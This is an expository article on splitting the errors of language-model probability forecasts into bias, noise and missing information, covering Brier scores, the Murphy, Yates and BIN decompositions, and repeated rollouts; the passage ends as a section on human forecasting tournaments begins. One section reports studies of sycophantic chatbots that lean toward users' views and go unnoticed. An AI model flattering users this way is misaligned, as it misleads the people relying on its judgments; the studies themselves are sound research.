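# Bias, noise and missing information in language model forecasts

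## Three ways a probability forecast can go wrong

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is to happen by a given date. Meteorologists, bookmakers and intelligence analysts have long made such forecasts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make them too, and the best models forecast about as well as skilled people. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but Wilson (2026) could not distinguish that margin from chance in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

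Individual forecasts still go badly wrong, for three reasons. A model may lean in one direction across many questions, which is bias. Its answers may vary for reasons unrelated to the event, which is noise. Or it may lack relevant facts. Each problem needs a different fix, so it helps to know which one caused the error.

### From question to probability

A forecasting question comes with a resolution rule, which names the exact event, the source that will settle it and the date, so that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable test environments for forecasting models, is typical. It gives the model the question, the resolution criteria and a forecast date to treat as today. It also includes a warning that overconfidence (probabilities too close to 0 or 1) and "reflexive hedging" (probabilities too close to 0.5) will both lower the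 score.

A language model's built-in information comes from its training text, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Later news reaches the model only if someone supplies it, so most forecasting systems include a search tool. The model in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has separate tools for searching a news archive, opening an article, and running Python code, for instance to count how often similar events have happened. It reads the results, reasons in writing, sometimes searches again, and then outputs a probability for each outcome.

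A single forecasting run, or rollout, is unstable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) attributes this instability to missed information, wrong initial estimates of how often such events happen, and randomness in how language models generate text. Its system runs several agents in parallel, each with its own searches. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, the system applies a fixed formula, Platt scaling, to push the combined probability away from 0.5. This step is needed because the models' forecasts are too cautious, such as 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.85.

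### Scoring the answer

The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of questions is the average. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

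Because the error is squared, a forecaster who reports *p* for an event with probability *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The first term remains even for a perfect forecaster, who still scores 0.25 on a fair coin toss.

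A raw Brier score means little without the base rate, the share of questions of a given kind that resolve Yes. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,427 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and found that 83% had resolved No. A program that answered 0.17 to every question would score about 0.14. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four older Claude models, without search, on up to 1,502 other Polymarket questions, and they scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate on these questions scored 0.216, so the models did slightly better than the base rate, even though their scores were worse than the 0.14 that the same method would get on the *Hindcast* questions.

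To beat the base rate, a forecaster needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gave 0.7 happen, and likewise for every other probability. The know-nothing program is perfectly calibrated on its own questions, because it gave each event a 17% chance and 17% of them happened, but it has no discrimination. A forecaster that gives 0.6 to every event that happens and 0.4 to every event that does not has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. It scores 0.16, when probabilities near 1 and 0 respectively would have scored close to 0. This error, called hedging, may not show up as bias, because the probabilities that are too low and those that are too high can cancel in the average.

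### Two heads in two tosses

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) introduced the BIN model, a statistical model that estimates bias, information and noise from forecasts and outcomes. They illustrate these components with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and players give the probability that both tosses land heads. The base rate is 0.25. Four kinds of player make the following forecasts, whose Brier scores can be calculated directly.

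| What the player knows and believes | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | Always 0.25 | ¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25² = 0.1875 |
| Knows the first toss | 0 after tails, 0.5 after heads | ½ × 0² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss, thinks heads has probability 0.6 | 0 after tails, 0.6 after heads | ½ × 0² + ¼ × 0.4² + ¼ × 0.6² = 0.13 |
| Knows the first toss and an unrelated toss, thinks both count | 1 if both are heads, otherwise 0 | Wrong by 1 in two of eight equally likely cases: 0.25 |

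The player who knows the first toss forecasts either 0 or 0.5. This variation correlates with the outcome, so it counts as information in the BIN model, and it lowers the score by 0.0625.

A player who also thinks the coin favours heads forecasts 0.3 on average, although two heads come up only a quarter of the time. This bias has little effect here, because saying 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error, and only in the half of the rounds where the first toss was heads. Larger biases matter much more. The added error grows with the square of the bias, so being off by 0.3 adds nine times as much as being off by 0.1.

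Trusting the unrelated toss worsens the score far more. The player who does so knows as much about the real tosses as the other two informed players, and the average forecast is exactly 0.25, so there is no bias. But this player scores worse than one who knows nothing. The forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, of which Satopää and colleagues count 0.0625 as information, because it varies with the outcome, and the remaining 0.125 as noise. Subtracting 0.0625 for information from the ignorant player's score of 0.1875 and adding 0.125 for noise gives the 0.25 in the table. A language model makes much the same mistake when it changes its forecast in response to an irrelevant article it finds in a search.

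### What nobody could have known

The player who knows the first toss and reasons correctly still scores 0.125. If the second toss has yet to happen, no one can do better, and this 0.125 is irreducible uncertainty. The additional 0.0625 in the ignorant player's score comes from missing information, because the first coin had already landed and the player could have learned the result. Missing information means facts available at the time of the forecast that the forecaster lacked or did not use.

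A perfect system would always answer mathematics questions correctly and with complete confidence, but even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain about some events. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) makes this contrast and gives markets and weather as examples of events with randomness that no forecaster can remove. How much uncertainty is irreducible, however, depends on what one counts as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. Fixing the date of the forecast settles much of what counts as knowable, but not all of it. For example, a central bank's committee may have voted the evening before the forecast, so that a handful of people know the result but no public source has it.

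AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues, limits the available information to a dated news archive and distinguishes three probabilities: the one the whole archive up to the forecast date would support, the one the articles the model found would support, and the one the model reported. The difference between the first two is the information gap, and the difference between the last two is the reporting gap. An article that the model opened and then ignored adds to the reporting gap, although by the definition above it is missing information just as much as an article the model never found. Nobody can observe the first two probabilities directly, so the distinction helps in reasoning about errors but does not by itself measure them.

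### One miss and many

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. The Millennium Problems are a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The forecast of 0.05 scores 0.9025, close to the worst possible.

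The forecasters may be biased towards predicting slow progress, or the AI companies may already have had results that outsiders could not see. The 5% may also have been noise, from forecasters who would have said 15% on another day. Or it may have been the best available forecast, since events with a 5% chance do happen one time in twenty. The forecast and the outcome fit all four explanations equally well. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in a single event "difficult, arguably impossible".

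Alexander argues that forecasters are biased because they have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts in the field dispute that there is a problem. The repeated misses may also be weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because one unexpectedly fast year can make dozens of AI forecasts wrong at once, so a long list of misses may reflect only a few independent surprises.

Bias is easier to detect over many unrelated questions than on a single one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from different companies on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. One of them, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.183, so its typical error on a question was about 0.43, the square root of that score. Its average error was +0.118, meaning that it overstated the chance of Yes on average. On any one question, a bias of that size is hard to distinguish from random error. Over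 568 questions, the random part of the average error shrinks to roughly 0.43/√568, or 0.02, which is much smaller than the bias of 0.118.

Telling noise from information also takes many questions, because it requires checking whether a forecaster's higher probabilities tend to fall on questions that resolve Yes. The variation that follows the outcomes in this way is information, and the rest is noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies this BIN split to a language model to compare the effects of different training rewards.

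### Why the cause matters

Suppose that many players know the first toss and each also trusts a different unrelated toss. Individually they score 0.25. Their average forecast is 0 when the first toss was tails and about 0.5 when it was heads, which scores 0.125 because averaging has removed all the noise. If they had all trusted the same unrelated toss, averaging would have removed none of it. Averaging also doesn't help a crowd in which everyone thinks heads has probability 0.6.

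*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule for averaging estimates. If *N* estimates each have error variance σ² and their errors correlate at ρ, the average has variance σ²/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*)ρσ². As *N* grows, this variance falls toward ρσ², while the bias doesn't change. In the paper's tests, which used rough numerical estimates rather than forecasts, the errors correlated at 0.70 to 0.95, so averaging any number of estimates would have removed at most 30% of the variance. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found consistent evidence in human forecasting tournaments, where simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

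Mixing models from different companies may not remove a bias either. All three of Spiro's models leaned towards Yes, by 0.07 to 0.14, and in *OptimismBench* (2026), which tests probability judgments about written scenarios, 14 of 16 models leaned towards optimism. Spiro also reports that the three models' errors correlate at 0.77, but this overstates how much bias they share, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome, which depends partly on luck. For example, two forecasters who correctly gave heads a probability of 0.5 before every toss of a fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither was biased.

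Search can supply missing facts. In the Hindcast experiments, Ye and colleagues ran nine models with and without an archive of Reddit posts written before each event. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, and the largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. It made forecasts worse when it contained only speculation. Facts also don't remove a forecaster's bias. Suppose a player forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, but thinks heads has probability 0.6. Without knowing either toss, the player always forecasts 0.36 and scores about 0.20 on average. Learning the first toss improves the average score to 0.13, but the player still thinks heads has probability 0.6.

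Sycophancy, which means leaning towards the user's view more than that view merits as evidence, is also hard for the user to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and 12 noticed no difference. Participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. An exploratory count in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants described a sycophantic AI as objective or unbiased about as often (7% of comments) as a less flattering one (8%).

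Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a model's default behaviour with its behaviour when instructed to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user pushed back against its answers on factual questions, the instructed version was right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%. Human participants, who discussed policy or drafted emails with one version or the other, found the instructed version less trustworthy and less satisfying. None of these studies asked for probabilities of future events, so they apply to forecasting only by analogy. A forecast can eventually be compared with what happened, but a user who asked one question has only one outcome, which is not enough to reveal a bias.

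## Statistical models that split the error

With a few hundred resolved forecasts, a researcher can divide the average Brier score into parts and see which part is large. The two older methods, by Murphy and Yates, use only algebra and work on any set of forecasts. The BIN model adds assumptions about how forecasters turn evidence into probabilities, which allow it to estimate bias, information and noise separately. These methods can give different results for the same forecaster, so it matters what each one measures.

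### Murphy's split

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed grouping together all forecasts that state the same probability. Suppose a share *w*ₖ of the forecasts state the probability *p*ₖ, and a share *q*ₖ of the events in that group happen. Within the group, the average Brier score is (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) averages this over all the groups and arrives at Murphy's formula, in which *ȳ* is the base rate:

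Brier score = Σ*w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ*w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

The first term, reliability, is the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Despite the name, lower values are better, and zero is best. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups' frequencies spread out around the base rate. A forecaster who sorts events well has high resolution, which lowers the score. The third term, uncertainty, is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate, and it depends only on the questions.

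Consider again the four players who forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads.

| Player | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Knows the first toss | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss, thinks heads has probability 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.13 |
| Knows the first toss, also trusts an unrelated toss | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

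The split works well for the player who thinks the coin favours heads, whose error appears only in reliability, but badly for the player who trusts an unrelated toss. This second player has no bias and knows the first toss, yet has the worst reliability in the table and a third of the resolution of the other informed players. The event happens half the time when this player says 1 and one time in six when the player says 0. A researcher who saw only reliability and resolution might conclude that the player needed recalibration and more facts, when the player only needed to ignore the unrelated toss.

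Murphy's uncertainty term includes missing information, such as the result of the first toss in the coin game, as well as irreducible uncertainty. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents with Polymarket prices, describes the whole term as irreducible. The term is the same for an agent and a market that face the same questions, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An agent can therefore beat the market only through better resolution or better reliability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved predictions, and that detecting an advantage half that size takes about four times as many.

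Real forecasts seldom repeat exactly, so researchers group nearby values, such as everything between 0.6 and 0.7. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the three terms may then not add up to the actual score, and mentions two extra terms that account for variation inside the groups. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) avoid grouping by fitting a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. They use the line to recalibrate the forecasts and count the resulting improvement as miscalibration. They also provide tests of whether two forecasters differ on one term. When applied to US inflation forecasts, the method showed that professional economists and ordinary consumers were similarly calibrated, but that the professionals discriminated significantly better. Earlier comparisons of overall scores had usually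 found no significant difference between economists and consumers. In a second application, to two forecasts of stock market volatility, the one with the better score was worse calibrated, so a researcher who tested only calibration would have rejected it.

### Yates's split

In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates proposed a split that needs no groups. Write *F* for the forecast and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 or 0:

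Brier score = Var(*F*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*F*, *Y*) + (mean of *F* − mean of *Y*)²

The last term is the square of the average error, so it isolates bias. The covariance measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with outcomes. The forecast variance is harder to interpret. It has a plus sign, so it adds to the error, but a forecaster whose answers never vary has no covariance either. Yates therefore advised forecasters to reduce the variance only as far as they can while still telling events apart.

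*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) presents a version of the split that divides the forecast variance into a necessary minimum and an excess. The minimum is the variance that would remain if the forecaster gave one fixed probability to all events that happened and another to all that did not. For the player who knows the first toss, the minimum is 0.021 and the excess is 0.042. The excess arises because the player says 0.5 after every first head, including when the second toss lands tails. The player has made no mistake, so the excess cannot simply be noise.

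*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rewrites the formula so that no term can be negative. If *a* is the standard deviation of the forecasts *F* and *b* is that of the outcomes *Y*, the score is (*a* − *b*)² + 2(*ab* − Cov(*F*, *Y*)) + (mean of *F* − mean of *Y*)². The first term is the variance mismatch and the second is the covariance deficit.

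| Player | Variance mismatch | Covariance deficit | Squared average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the first toss | 0.033 | 0.092 | 0 |
| Knows the first toss, thinks heads has probability 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.0025 |
| Knows the first toss, also trusts an unrelated toss | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

All three terms reach zero only for a forecaster who gives 1 to every event that happens and 0 to every event that doesn't, so even the player who knows the first toss and reasons perfectly has a positive mismatch and a positive deficit. The player who trusts the unrelated toss has no mismatch, because those forecasts vary exactly as much as the outcomes. The covariance deficit therefore mixes noise, missing information and irreducible uncertainty.

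Comparing the variance of the forecasts with their covariance with the outcomes comes closer to isolating noise. The two are equal for any perfectly calibrated forecaster, however well or badly informed, so any surplus variance is a sign of noise, as it was for the player who trusts the unrelated toss. But the player who thinks heads has probability 0.6 also has a surplus, of 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015, although nothing in that player's forecasts is random. Satopää and colleagues argue that bias and noise are always entangled in this way on a scale that ends at 0 and 1. For instance, a forecaster whose average forecast is close to 1 has little room to vary.

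### Many forecasts of one question

A researcher can split a language model's error further by asking it the same question many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question for most of their tasks. In the Brier version of their method, the average squared error on a question equals the squared distance between the outcome and the average answer, which they call squared bias, plus the variance of the answers around their average.

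This measures run-to-run variation directly. Hägele and colleagues also assume that the right answer involves no chance, which is reasonable for the multiple-choice and coding tasks in the paper but not for forecasts. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 in half of its rollouts and 0.8 in the other half. The variance is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, although the model's average answer is exactly right. The measured bias on a single question therefore includes luck, and only averaging over many questions can remove it.

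Hägele and colleagues summarise their results by the share of error that is variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that if a model's most common answer is correct, practically all of its error on that question counts as variance, however rarely it gives a different answer. The Brier version has a similar problem when a model answers only 0 or 1. If the model is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, the squared bias is *e*² and the variance is *e*(1 − *e*), so the variance share is 1 − *e*, which is the model's accuracy on that question.

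### How the BIN model works

The BIN model does not require repeated questions and works on an unbounded scale. It starts from a hypothetical quantity, *S*, which is the sum of all influences for and against an event, including those yet to occur. The event happens if *S* is above zero. Across questions, *S* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean *m* that reproduces the base rate.

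The base rate equals Φ(*m*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A base rate of 0.5 gives *m* = 0, and a base rate of 0.2 gives *m* = −0.84. The inverse of Φ, called the probit, turns any probability into a position on the same scale, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2.

The forecaster cannot see *S*. From the signals they have noticed, some relevant and some not, they form an interpretation, *Z*, which also follows a normal distribution. The three components describe how *Z* relates to *S*:

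- Bias: μ = mean of *Z* − mean of *S*
- Information: γ = Cov(*Z*, *S*)
- Noise: δ = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *S*)

Information ranges from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the base rate, to 1, for one who knows everything. Noise starts at 0 and has no upper limit. On this scale, more bias shifts the mean of *Z* without changing its variance, and more noise increases the variance without changing the mean or the covariance. This separation solves the problem of entanglement.

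The last step turns *Z* into a probability. A forecaster who believes that *Z* contains no bias or noise thinks that *S* differs from *Z* only because of signals they have not seen, and those have a variance of 1 − γ. The chance that *S* is above zero is then

*p* = Φ(*Z*/√(1 − γ))

A forecaster with information of 0.5 and an interpretation of 0.5 reports a probability of Φ(0.71), or 0.76. A bias of +0.5 would raise the interpretation to 1 and the forecast to 0.92.

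Satopää and colleagues also assume that events are independent and share one base rate. They tested their estimation method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 questions each, and the typical error in the recovered parameters stayed below 0.14. Moderate dependence between events, or distributions with more extreme values than a bell curve, did not greatly distort the results. These tests show that the method can recover parameters from forecasters who behave roughly as the model assumes, but they don't show whether real forecasters behave that way.

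### Why forecasters must be unaware of their faults

The formula for *p* assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. This assumption is strong, but nobody could estimate the components without it.

A sensible forecaster who has information of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, and knows it, would trust *Z* less and move every forecast towards the base rate. Satopää and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts are statistically identical to those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with information of γ²/(γ + δ), in this case 0.25. The first forecaster has seen a lot of evidence, half of it irrelevant, and allowed for that, while the second has seen less evidence and misread none of it. Their probabilities have the same spread and the same relation to the outcomes, so the two forecasters would be indistinguishable with any amount of data.

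Satopää and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when a proper scoring rule rewards the forecasters. Forecasters who knew of an error would correct it to improve their expected score, so they must not know about any error that remains. This argument is weaker for a language model, which may have learned in training to be cautious about weak evidence in general, without identifying any particular error. Its developers may also apply a recalibration formula afterwards. If that caution is well judged, the BIN model will estimate low information and no noise, even if the language model's reading of the evidence is very noisy.

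### Comparing two groups

Satopää and colleagues designed the model to explain why one group of forecasters does better than another, such as a trained group and an untrained control group. The two groups share a base rate, and each has its own bias, information and noise. Three more parameters describe how strongly interpretations of the same event vary together within each group and between the two, for a total of ten.

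The estimation is Bayesian. It starts by treating all combinations of parameter values as equally likely, then uses the forecasts and outcomes to work out which are more plausible. A computer draws thousands of combinations in proportion to their plausibility. If the trained group has less noise than the control group in 99% of the draws, the probability that training reduced noise is 0.99.

Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have to be changed because their probits are infinite. Satopää and colleagues changed them to 0.0001 and 0.9999 in the 2021 paper, and to 0.01 and 0.99 in a later paper on combining forecasts. The probit of 0.0001 is −3.7 and the probit of 0.01 is −2.3, so a group that often answers 0 will appear more variable under the first rule than under the second.

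The final step is to divide the difference in Brier scores among bias, noise and information. This is hard because the effect of each component depends on the others. In one of the paper's examples, the base rate is 0.5 and neither group is biased. The control group has no information and unlimited noise, so its forecasts jump at random between 0 and 1 and its average score is 0.5. The treatment group has perfect information and no noise, so it scores 0.

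If the control group gains perfect information first, its score stays at 0.5 because its forecasts are still too noisy to reflect what it knows. Removing the noise then lowers the score by 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the group always forecasts 0.5 and scores 0.25, and perfect information lowers the score by the remaining 0.25. To avoid favouring one order, Satopää and colleagues average each component's contribution over all orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. Information accounts for (0 + 0.25)/2 = 1/8 of a Brier point and noise for (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 3/8. When bias differs too, there are six orders to average.

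The shares add up to the whole improvement, but each share can differ from what its remedy would achieve alone. In this example, giving the group information would not improve its score, although the share for information is 1/8. Removing its noise would improve the score by 1/4, although the share for noise is 3/8. The shares also divide the improvement that the fitted model implies, which can differ from the observed improvement. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the two differed by about one to two percentage points of the untrained model's score.

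### Exaggeration and hedging

Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, not bias. This is reasonable because adding random variation to calibrated forecasts pushes many of them too close to 0 or 1. But overconfidence can also come from a consistent habit of exaggerating, which is not random.

The following independent check applies the model's equations to such cases and does not come from the BIN papers. The base rate is 0.5, and the forecaster has information of 0.5, no bias and no noise, so the forecaster's probits follow a standard normal distribution. A hedger with the same knowledge halves every probit, which turns a forecast of 0.84 into 0.69, and an exaggerator doubles every probit, which turns it into 0.98.

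| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | BIN information | BIN noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.167 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hedger | 0.180 | 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exaggerator | 0.180 | 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The two habits add the same amount of error, and Murphy's split correctly assigns all of it to reliability. Resolution stays the same because all three forecasters have the same information. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, which undoes both the halving and the doubling.

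The BIN estimates are misleading about both the exaggerator's information and its noise. The exaggerator knows nothing more than the honest forecaster and would give the same forecast if asked again, but in the estimates it appears to have much more information and a good deal of noise. Averaging its repeated forecasts would not remove any of this "noise", because they would all be the same.

The model has no valid exact solution for the hedger. The halved probits have a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.354 with *S*, so the parameters must satisfy (γ + δ)/(1 − γ) = 0.25 and γ/√(1 − γ) = 0.354. The only solution with positive information is γ = 0.297 and δ = −0.121, but under the 2021 definition the noise δ cannot be negative.

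Given one forecast per question and many questions, the best fit among the permitted values has no noise and information of 0.20. With no noise, the model implies perfectly calibrated forecasts, so the spread of the probits alone determines the information γ through γ/(1 − γ) = 0.25, which gives γ = 0.20. Any noise above zero would imply overconfidence and fit a hedger even worse. The hedger therefore appears to have lost more than half of the information in the honest forecasts, although its only fault is excessive caution.

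In the later paper, Satopää and colleagues describe underconfidence as noise that moves opposite to the relevant signals. This fits the hedger reasonably well, since the hedger's interpretation is the honest one minus part of it. But it does not correct the estimate, because this kind of noise is what makes δ negative.

Researchers can detect the problem by comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score the fitted model implies. An actual score that is clearly better suggests hedging. Here, the model implies a score of 0.218 for a forecaster with information of 0.20, but the hedger scores 0.180.

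The mistake matters for judging remedies because language models often hedge. If a developer recalibrated a hedging model with a fixed formula and compared the forecasts before and after, the BIN model could show a gain in information, although the formula cannot supply facts. Satopää and colleagues found that recalibration produced most of the information gain from one of their methods for combining human forecasts. They interpret the gain as the merging of facts that different people held. That explanation makes sense for a crowd, but not for a single forecaster who already had all the facts and understated them.

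When the base rate is low, hedging also looks like upward bias. If 20% of events happen and the honest forecaster again has information of 0.5, the honest forecasts average 0.20 and the halved ones average 0.30. Solving the BIN equations for the halved forecasts gives a bias of +0.34 on the probit scale, again with negative noise. This is bias by definition, because the forecasts overstate the chance of Yes on average. But subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would be the wrong correction, because the forecasts above 0.5 are already too low. The base rate was about 0.19 in the tournament data that Satopää and colleagues analysed, so some of the upward bias they estimated may have been hedging.

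### What counts as Yes

Whether a forecaster is biased also depends on how the questions are worded. "Will the president leave office before July?" and "Will the president still be in office in July?" are about the same event. A forecast of 0.3 for the first is equivalent to a forecast of 0.7 for the second, and the two get the same Brier score.

Rewording questions can turn bias into noise in the BIN model without changing any score. Suppose a forecaster has information of 0.5, no noise and a bias of +0.5, at a base rate of 0.5. A researcher rewords a random half of the questions in the opposite direction and converts the recorded forecasts to match. The score on every question stays the same, but half of the forecasts are now too high and half are too low, so the bias averages out to zero. In the BIN equations, the variance of the interpretations rises by the square of the bias, 0.25, while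 their covariance with *S* stays the same. The forecaster now has information of 0.5, noise of 0.25 and no bias. Yates's squared average error also disappears, and Murphy's uncertainty term rises to 0.25 if the original base rate was not 0.5.

Satopää and colleagues avoided this arbitrariness by orienting every question so that Yes meant a change from the status quo. Bias then means overestimating or underestimating change. Many questions for language models follow no such rule. Spiro, for example, found that three models leaned towards Yes on questions as Metaculus users had phrased them. That lean could come from a tendency to predict change or a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. Researchers cannot separate these causes by converting recorded forecasts. They would have to reword the questions and ask the models again.

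### Omniscience as the ceiling

In the BIN model, information reaches 1 only when the forecaster knows every signal, including future ones. A forecaster with information of 0.45 therefore falls 0.55 short of omniscience, but the model does not indicate how much of that gap anyone could have closed. The "maximum achievable" improvements that Satopää and colleagues calculate have the same limitation, because they assume a forecaster with no bias, no noise and complete knowledge.

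Comparing two groups is more useful here. If both forecast the same questions on the same day and one has higher information, the difference is the least that the other group missed. It is only a minimum because both groups may have overlooked the same facts. A language model could be compared with human experts or with the same model using a better search tool. The comparison is valid only if neither group hedges more than the other.

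### Rollouts, training runs and models as forecasters

The BIN model treats the members of a group as exchangeable. They can disagree about any one event, but the model assumes they all have the same expected bias, information and noise. This simplification kept the number of parameters manageable when the model was applied to thousands of tournament volunteers. Before applying BIN to language models, a researcher has to decide what counts as a forecaster.

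Rollouts of one model with one prompt fit the assumption best, because nothing distinguishes the first from the fifth. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used five rollouts on each of 965 questions and fitted the BIN model to all 4,825 forecasts together. If a researcher entered the five forecasts of one event as forecasts of separate events, the estimates would look more certain than they are, because the five are not independent tests. If the researcher entered them as five forecasters of the same event, they could be used to estimate ρ, the covariance between the forecasters' interpretations.

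Suppose the information is 0.3, the noise is 0.4 and ρ is 0.6. The variance of each interpretation is 0.7, of which 0.6 is common to all rollouts and 0.1 varies between them. Averaging the probits of many rollouts removes that 0.1, reducing the noise from 0.4 to 0.3. The remaining noise comes from mistakes that every rollout makes, such as giving weight to the same irrelevant article. A model can therefore be very noisy in the BIN sense while giving almost the same answer every time.

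Rollouts can also differ without any noise. Suppose half of a model's rollouts find the result of the first coin toss and the other half find nothing. Those that find nothing forecast 0.25, and the others forecast 0 or 0.5. Hägele and colleagues' method would record a variance of 0.0156 on every question, even though each forecast is the best possible given what the rollout found. Averaging the two kinds of forecast improves the expected score from 0.156 to 0.141, but giving every rollout the missing result would improve it to 0.125. The averaged forecast is also too close to 0.25. When the first toss was heads, it is 0.375, but the true chance is 0.5.

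The estimated effect of noise can change sign depending on how the researcher combines the rollouts. For one trained model in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, lower noise accounted for an improvement of 1.1% of the untrained model's score when each rollout counted as a separate forecast. When the median of five rollouts counted as the forecast, noise instead made the score 1.5% worse.

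The same paper repeated some of its training with three different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and treated the resulting models as separate experts. Exchangeability is reasonable here too, but noise now includes the quirks each model happened to acquire in training. If a developer releases only one of those models, its quirks will affect every forecast it makes, and running it more often won't remove them.

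Models from different companies fit the assumption least well. If one model has a bias of +0.5, another has a bias of −0.5 and neither has any noise, a BIN analysis that puts them in one group will estimate no bias and noise of 0.25. These estimates are useful to someone who plans to average the two models' forecasts, because the errors cancel. For someone who uses only one of the models, both estimates are wrong. Estimating each model's parameters separately would solve this, but Satopää and colleagues explain that giving every forecaster their own parameters is difficult, because the information attributed to each must be consistent with what they share. For example, two forecasters who each hold more than half of all the information must have some of it in common.

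## Experiments in human forecasting tournaments

The most detailed evidence on what reduces each kind of error comes from studies of human forecasters. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments between five university groups. Satopää and colleagues count over 20,000 forecasters and a million forecasts in these tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year and ran experiments on its own volunteers. Satopää and colleagues later used these data for the first application of the BIN model.

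### Training, teams and superforecasters

A typical question, opened on 1 September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of that year. It did not. Volunteers gave a probability, could change it whenever they liked, and knew they would be graded by Brier score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes 743 participants from the first two years as above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

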